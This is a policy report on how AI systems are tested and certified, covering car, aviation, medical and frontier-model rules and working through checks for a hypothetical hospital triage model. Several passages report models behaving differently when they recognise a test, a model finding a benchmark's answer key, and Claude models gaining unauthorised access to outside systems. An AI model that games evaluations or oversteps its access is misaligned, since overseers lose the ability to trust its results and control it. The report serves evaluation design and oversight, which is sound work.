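Here v is the speed at which the gap is closing and β is the car's maximum deceleration, normally 6 metres per second squared. The car gets ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking force. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the limit is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. The requirement applies if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

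A test can show whether a car met this requirement on one occasion, but not how often it would fail. The rule also applies in all environmental conditions, so one success on a dry road would be weak evidence of compliance.

For unlisted situations, the manufacturer must generate its own scenarios from the operational design domain, and the values it uses for critical scenarios "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases". This is one of the few passages in any of these rules that directly addresses inputs missing from the data. The car must also detect when it is leaving its domain, for example because of snow, fog or darkness, and bring itself to a safe stop. Authorities verify the manufacturer's documents through spot checks and tests, and may test any performance requirement themselves.

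In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to approve unlimited numbers of cars for one use, automated valet parking at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. For this use, the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios. In one test, the tester places an object in the car's path at up to eight locations, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. But the manufacturer specifies the size of the smallest object its system must detect. A car that cannot detect a crawling child could therefore pass with a larger object, unless the authority objected to the manufacturer's choice.

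#### Unknown hazards

Two voluntary standards deal with unfamiliar situations more directly. The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise without any part breaking, such as when a camera mistakes a reflection for a person. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to test the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no universal limit on that risk. A developer could use the Good–Turing estimate to show how often new kinds of hazard still turn up, but not how severe they are.

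UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It also requires the developer to keep checking the safety case after release. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a car enters a closed lane at fewer than one in 1,000 closures. The developer has to track an indicator of whether the claim still holds, and correct the system or the safety case if cars enter closed lanes more often. This addresses a weakness of process rules, since a company can follow a process and still be wrong about the result. However, the developer chooses the indicators and their thresholds.

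#### Permission in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and do not need approval before selling them. NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until July 31, 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases and work zones.

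California requires a permit to deploy autonomous vehicles. Under rules adopted in 2018, a company must describe its operational design domain and certify, based on its own tests, that its vehicles are safe for public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend the permit if it finds a danger, and it used this kind of power to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026. The department can act on failures it did not predict, but it usually does so only after they have occurred in public.

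### Aircraft and medical devices

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has some of the most specific guidance on sampling. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist or work with people and that stop learning before they enter service. The applicant defines the operational design domain as a set of measurable parameters, which for a camera that helps a pilot land might include distance, approach angle, light and runway type. The applicant must then show that the training and test data represent this domain, and must monitor in flight whether inputs stay inside it.

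The guidance also calls for a quantified limit on how much worse the system could perform on new data than in training, and a check of that limit on test data. This is closer to statistical coverage than anything in the AI Act. But the theoretical limits described earlier are loose for flexible networks, and they assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. The guidance is not binding. EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The omnibus also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

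In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical software before sale. The manufacturer declares the intended use and runs the tests, and the FDA judges whether the results are good enough for that device. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends test data that are separate from the training data and represent the intended patients, results for important subgroups, and confidence intervals. The FDA does not set a single maximum failure rate for all devices, which is sensible because a missed tumour and an imprecise measurement do different amounts of harm.

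The FDA also has an unusually clear process for updates. When a manufacturer first applies, it can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes, the tests each change must pass and the risks each could introduce. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that fit it without a new application. For example, the maker of a tumour detector could plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, and commit to releasing the update only if it detects at least 90% of tumours on a fresh set of labelled scans. A change outside the plan may need another review, so the approach works best for shifts that the manufacturer can foresee.

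### Frontier models before release

The most capable AI models have fewer settled testing rules than cars or medical devices. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

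The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the government would not disclose how the framework works, so outsiders can't tell which tests a model faces or what result would delay its release. Thirty days is enough to sample millions of answers automatically. Finding test requests that resemble future use is harder, and OpenAI relied on its own records of real conversations to do it.

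The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate". A company that signs it could still decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

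### Who tests, and what an update triggers

The table compares the more developed rules. "Conditions" means the declared conditions of use.

| Rule or standard | Main requirement | Who runs the tests | Conditions | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | process, with thresholds the provider chooses | provider; outside bodies assess some systems | intended purpose | new assessment if the change is substantial |
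| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | process | provider, sometimes with outside evaluators | intended tasks and permitted uses | continuing risk assessment |
| UN Regulation 185 | argument and audited process | manufacturer; authority assesses and can test | operating domain | authority decides whether to reassess |
| EU driverless approval | argument, listed scenarios and an optional number | manufacturer; authority makes spot checks | operating domain | manufacturer follows an approved update process |
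| ISO 21448 | process | developer | operating domain | developer reassesses the risk |
| UL 4600 | argument | developer; independent assessor reviews | operating domain | developer revises the safety case |
| California permit | company's certification | company | operating domain | state reviews changes to the domain |
| EASA guidance | process, with limits the applicant calculates | applicant; agency reviews | operating domain | agency approves major changes |
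| FDA review | evidence judged device by device | manufacturer; agency reviews | intended use | new application, unless an authorised plan covers the change |

Nearly all existing rules require the vendor to state where or for what the system is meant to work. But a list of conditions does not specify the distribution of inputs. For example, "urban roads, day and night, no snow" omits the share of driving that happens at night, which made a fivefold difference to the miss rate of the detector discussed earlier.

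### Do process rules let vendors choose their own tests?

The main argument for regulating the development process is that the numbers people care about most are often impossible to measure before release. Aviation regulators reached this conclusion about ordinary software long ago. They require a stricter development process for software whose failure would do more harm, rather than asking developers to measure whether the software meets the one-in-a-billion target.

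Fixed tests also have a drawback, because developers can tune a system to pass them. Some of the defended Go programs withstood every known attack but lost to new ones. A list of manoeuvres also goes out of date, while a rule requiring each company to search for hazards in its own operating domain can adapt to new designs and places. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, similarly argues that rules should define the safety goals and let manufacturers choose how to meet them.

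The objection is that a vendor can then choose an easy test, because it picks the operating domain, generates the scenarios, sets the coverage target and judges most of the results. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, warned NHTSA that without meaningful independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough for public roads.

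Carmakers make a similar complaint through the Alliance, which told NHTSA that regulating a process "does not establish a safety performance floor" and that the draft global rules had no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. It also objected that nobody can yet measure the draft's general standard of driving at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance has an interest in keeping self-certification, and it doubts that outside reviewers would remove the subjectivity. But it is right about the missing floor, because two manufacturers could follow the same process, reach different views of acceptable risk, and both comply if their assessors agreed with them.

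An assessor who only reads a company's documents can find gaps in its argument, but one who can also run new tests can find failures that the company missed or left out. The EU's driving rules and Regulation 185 are therefore stronger than rules that require only paperwork, although they do not guarantee that an authority will run many tests or choose difficult ones.

Some governments may move further towards regulating company procedures rather than testing products. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that carmakers manage AI through audited company procedures for data, training, testing and changes. Carmakers would not need AI-specific product tests or a new vehicle approval after each model update. They could release frequent safety fixes more easily, but an authority could learn that an update had made the car worse only from the company's own tests or from failures on the road.

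## Which checks could a vendor be required to run, and what would each show?

A regulator or buyer can keep a vendor from choosing an easy test by specifying the required evidence in the rule or contract. The table lists eleven checks they could require.

| Check | Evidence the vendor must supply | Claim it supports | Cost | How a vendor could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared domain with exclusions | conditions of use, how often each occurs, and what the system does outside them | the other results apply to this use | low | exclude hard cases on paper, then sell to customers who have them |
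| Overlap audit | access for an outsider to search the training data | the test cases were new to the system | low to moderate | leave out a dataset, or train on reworded test cases |
| Sealed test | results on cases that only a third party holds | the failure rate on cases like these is below a limit | high, but vendors can share it | submit many versions until one passes |
| Results by condition | failures and number of cases for each condition | no listed condition has a failure rate above its limit | moderate, since rare conditions need extra cases | merge a weak group into a larger one |
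| Declared shifts | worst failure rate over a stated range of changes | the system tolerates changes within that range | low if existing cases can be reused | declare only mild changes |
| Held-out environments | results from sites or simulators absent from training | performance carries over to similar environments | high | pick sites that resemble the training sites |
| Failure search | failures found, methods used and hours spent | a search of this size found nothing worse | moderate to high | hire weak searchers |
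| Detector miss rate | misses for each kind of unfamiliar input, and false alarms | the detector catches the kinds in the test | moderate | test only obviously foreign inputs |
| Staged release | results at each stage, with a rule for stopping | the failure rate in real use is acceptable so far | moderate, plus delayed sales | start at the easiest sites |
| Incident reports | failures in use, and the amount of use | the failure rate has not risen since release | low, but continuing | avoid looking for failures |
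| Retest after updates | results for the new version on the same checks | earlier claims hold for the version on sale | part of the original cost each time | describe a large change as minor |

The pass marks depend on how much harm a failure does. According to Lohn, IEC 61508, a general safety standard, has four levels for equipment that is used only occasionally, with tolerable failure rates from about 1 in 10 uses to 1 in 10,000. Carmakers choose a level based on how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily a driver could regain control. A vendor can therefore justify a looser limit by narrowing the domain or adding a person who can intervene effectively.

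### Did the system see the test during training?

A system can answer test cases from memory if it trained on them. Suppose a model fails on 3% of new cases, but 40% of the test cases were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its measured failure rate is then only 1.8%.

An overlap audit searches the training data for exact copies and near-copies of test records, and for related records, such as another hospital visit by a patient in the test set. An auditor can run the search on the vendor's computers and take away only the counts, so the vendor doesn't have to hand over its data. Searching the data directly is much more reliable than the indirect methods that outsiders use when training data are secret.

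A leak can raise scores even if it contains no test cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on invented documents describing how evaluations are designed. The models then appeared safer on safety benchmarks, without mentioning in their reasoning that they were being tested. Auditors should therefore search the training data for descriptions of the test as well as its contents.

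Models with internet access can also find answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that identified BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, as the likely source of its questions and then found the answer key.

### Keeping a test sealed

In a sealed test, a third party keeps the cases from the vendor and runs the system on them. In January 2025, the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to many of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether it kept that agreement.

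A vendor can also beat a sealed test by taking it repeatedly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. On that site, people vote for the better of two answers. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

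The tester can correct for repeated attempts by limiting their number and reporting only "pass" or "fail". A vendor whose first nine versions failed then learns only that they failed, so it cannot adapt the tenth to particular cases. For ten attempts, the tester allows each version a 0.5% chance of passing by luck instead of 5%, which keeps the total chance of a lucky pass at or below 5%. If no failures are allowed, the number of cases needed rises from 3.0/p to 5.3/p, where p is the failure rate to rule out, so the test is less than twice as long. If the tester also reveals scores or failed cases, the vendor learns more and the tester has to replace the cases sooner.

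### Models that recognise a test

A sampled result applies to real use only if the system treats a test case as it would treat the same case in use. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had deliberately installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this, because the software would have turned the controls on each time.

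A language model could do something similar without anyone programming it to. Suppose it recognises a share r of its tests, never fails on those, and treats all real use as real. If it passes n tests, the 95% bound on its failure rate in use is

3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the model recognises none of the 3,000 tests it passes (r = 0), the bound is 1 in 1,000. If it recognises half, they count as only 1,500 tests, and if it recognises 99%, they count as 30 and the bound is about 1 in 10. No number of passing tests gives a bound if the tester cannot limit r.

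Leading models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. The models ranked a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each did better than their predecessors.

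Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites research by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which open models behaved much the same whether or not their reasoning mentioned a test. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that mentioning a test in its reasoning made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of their written reasoning records, though a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

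Anthropic also checks a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. In the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this recognition appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust the safety results, or in which direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in at least one case an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

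Training a model against bad behaviour can make its test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, and covert behaviour became rarer in tests. The models also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

A rule could require the vendor to report how recognisable each test is, which Li and colleagues' method can measure. It could also require the vendor to build tests from real use, or to compare test results with behaviour after release. An evaluator with access to the model's internals could try adjusting its internal activity so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. Their result shows that the method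 can work on a difference the researchers created, which may be easier to remove than one that arose in ordinary training.

### The checks applied to a hospital triage model

Suppose a company sells a model that sorts patients arriving at emergency departments. The model reads a patient's age, vital signs and nurse's notes, then marks the patient "see now" or "can wait", or leaves the decision to a nurse. About 5% of arrivals turn out to be critical, meaning that within 24 hours they die or need intensive care or emergency surgery. A miss is a critical patient marked "can wait". Hospitals buying the model want it to miss fewer than 2% of critical patients. The product and its numbers are invented, but the pass marks follow from the statistics described earlier.

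| Check | Requirement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Declared domain | adults with notes in English; excludes children, pregnancy and mass-casualty events | a nurse decides every excluded case |
| Overlap audit | search the training data for test patients and test hospitals | none found |
| Sealed test | 2,000 critical patients and 1,000 others | at most 29 misses, and at most 275 of the others marked "see now" |
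| Results by condition | 300 critical patients in each of 12 groups, such as people over 80 | at most 8 misses in each group |
| Declared shifts | over-80s rise from 20% to 50% of critical patients; oxygen readings are missing | estimated miss rate stays below 2% |
| Held-out environments | 20 hospitals absent from training, with 100 critical patients from each | at most 5 misses at each hospital |
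| Failure search | 200 hours by emergency doctors, plus 100,000 automatically reworded notes | at most 1 miss in 46 new critical cases of each suspected weak kind |
| Detector miss rate | 300 records of each of five unfamiliar kinds | at most 8 of each kind not sent to a nurse, and at most 5% of ordinary patients sent |
| Staged release | four hospitals, at first with the model's output hidden from staff | pause after 12 or more misses in a batch of 500 critical patients |
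| Incident reports | staff reports and a monthly search of hospital records | company reports every serious miss within three days |
| Retest after updates | sealed test for every new version, with at most ten attempts | at most 24 misses |

A model that misses 2% of critical patients has a 4% chance of passing the sealed test, while one that misses 1% has a 98% chance. A model that misses 1.5% meets the hospitals' target but would fail about half the time. Its vendor could improve its odds of passing by paying for more test cases. The limit on how many other patients can be marked "see now" is necessary because a model that marked everyone "see now" would never miss a critical patient but would be useless for triage.

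Finding 2,000 critical patients requires the records of about 40,000 arrivals. If two doctors each spend five minutes checking every critical case, at $150 an hour, their time costs $50,000.

Testing 12 groups makes it harder for an acceptable model to pass. If the groups were separate samples, a model that missed 2% of critical patients in every group would have an 85% chance of passing in any one group but a 14% chance of passing in all 12. A model that missed 1% would have about a 96% chance of passing in all 12. A buyer who adds groups should therefore pay for larger samples or expect to reject more acceptable models.

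The 20 hospitals can be the same ones that supply the sealed test. If the tester picks them at random and the model passes at all of them, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that it would fail this check at fewer than 14% of similar hospitals. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 hospitals. A model that missed 10% of critical patients at one hospital would still have a 6% chance of passing there. If misses cluster in a few hospitals, 2,000 patients would provide less evidence than 2,000 independent tests.

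The tester can calculate the effect of an older population from existing results. If the model misses 0.8% of younger critical patients and 2% of those over 80, its overall miss rate rises from 1.04% to 1.4% when over-80s grow from 20% to 50% of critical patients. To measure the effect of missing oxygen readings, the tester can delete them from the same 2,000 records and run the model again.

A new disease is much harder to prepare for. In early 2020, some Covid-19 patients had dangerously low oxygen but little trouble breathing, a combination that a model trained on older records might have handled badly. No declared shift would have included this combination, so the hospitals would have depended on the detector, their nurses and the stopping rule.

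Doctors may know where to search for failures. For example, beta blockers, a common heart medicine, can hide the fast pulse that often signals severe bleeding. If doctors suspect that the system misses such cases, the tester collects 46 new critical cases involving these drugs. If the system misses at most one, the tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate for critical patients on beta blockers is below 10%. Otherwise, the vendor has to fix the weakness or leave patients on these drugs to a nurse.

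#### After the hospitals install it

The four hospitals each receive 200 patients a day and together see about 40 critical patients a day, so the trial reaches 2,000 critical patients in 50 days. The model's mistakes cannot harm anyone during this stage because staff cannot see its output. It is also hard for a model to behave differently under test, because the patients are real and nothing in their records indicates that staff will not see the output.

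Once staff use the output, the stopping rule limits the damage from an unexpected change. If the model missed 1% of critical patients, it would trigger a pause by chance in about 1 of every 200 batches, with 500 critical patients in each batch. If its miss rate rose to 3%, the chance of a pause would be 82% after one batch and 97% within two, which would take 25 days. But the model would miss about 30 critical patients in those 25 days, so the rule can't replace testing beforehand.

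A vendor could compare two sources of incident reports to estimate how many misses appear in neither. Suppose staff report 12 misses in three months, a search of hospital records finds 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The search found two-thirds of the misses that staff reported. If it found the same share of all misses, there were about 30, including about 6 on neither list. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to omit the same kinds of miss.

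A vendor's own search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The company searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It found a fourth while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company had overlooked this incident because its automated search missed some of the tests with internet access. A later scan of about 481 million records found no other incident as severe.

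For updates, the limit falls from 29 misses to 24 because the vendor gets ten attempts. A model that misses 1% of critical patients still has an 84% chance of passing on any one attempt.

### Who should run the tests?

The vendor knows its system best, so it can search for failures and measure results by condition at the lowest cost. But it also has the most to gain from a pass, so an independent tester should hold the sealed cases, run the overlap audit and repeat a sample of the vendor's other tests. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside tester's findings depend on access.

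A reviewer can find some errors just by reading documents. METR (2026) examined a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

Brief tests before release can leave large gaps. Claude Mythos 5 was tested on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the results could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on other evidence, including Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

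Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal report that were missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

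Anthropic announced broader access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to its staff's, and the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require redactions, and those to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR was free to disclose this. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

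Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. The essay came out a month before the new terms, but those terms still rest on an agreement with Anthropic, not a legal right.

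A rule could reduce this dependence by having a regulator assign the tester and collect the fee from the vendor. It could also guarantee access for a fixed period, prohibit vetoes, and require each review to state whether redactions affected its conclusions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

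### Should the law prescribe tests at all?

Required tests are hardest on small vendors, because the number of cases depends on the pass mark, not the company's size. A start-up selling the triage model to two hospitals would need the same 2,000 critical patients as a large competitor. If ten vendors shared a sealed test, each would pay $5,000 for the doctors' checking instead of $50,000. A regulator could also let a small vendor start by running the model at one hospital with its output hidden from staff, which would cover 2,000 critical patients in 200 days. Waiving the test is harder to justify, because a patient the model misses is in the same danger whoever sold it.

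A certificate can also make buyers less careful. They would be likely to read "certified safe" as meaning that the triage model can handle a new disease or an untested group of patients. A more accurate certificate would give the software version, the test date, the declared domain and the limit the model met. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend that developers document how they built their tests, so that users can judge what the results mean.

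Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test for mistakes. Suppose 1% of the 2,000 patients labelled critical were actually fine. A perfect model would mark those 20 patients "can wait", which would count as 20 of its 29 allowed misses. Vendors should therefore be able to appeal individual cases to independent doctors, even though the tester would then have to replace every case the vendor had seen. Publishing cases that are no longer in use would let everyone else check their quality.

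Some critics of prescribed tests would rather make vendors pay for the harm they cause. A vendor facing large damages has a reason to test, and it can choose whatever method finds the most failures for the money. Lohn lists penalties, limited approval and finding faults before release among the standard ways to make critical products safer. But liability works poorly if victims cannot identify the cause of the harm. A patient who waited four hours may never learn that a model made the decision. Liability also deters less if the vendor cannot pay the full damages, since a company with $1 million has little more to lose from a $50 million judgment than from a $1 million one.

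Compulsory insurance would help pay claims, and an insurer could charge more for systems with poor test results. Insurers also collect claims data that the vendor does not control. For example, a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, cited in Jang's work on driverless cars, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and a new system has none. Jang measured how much weight an insurer should give to a city's own crash record when predicting its future crash rate, with the rest going to a broader average. Even for the four cities in the Waymo data described earlier, the weight was only 12% to 46%. An insurer covering the triage model for the first time would have no loss record, so it would probably need to ask for many of the same tests.
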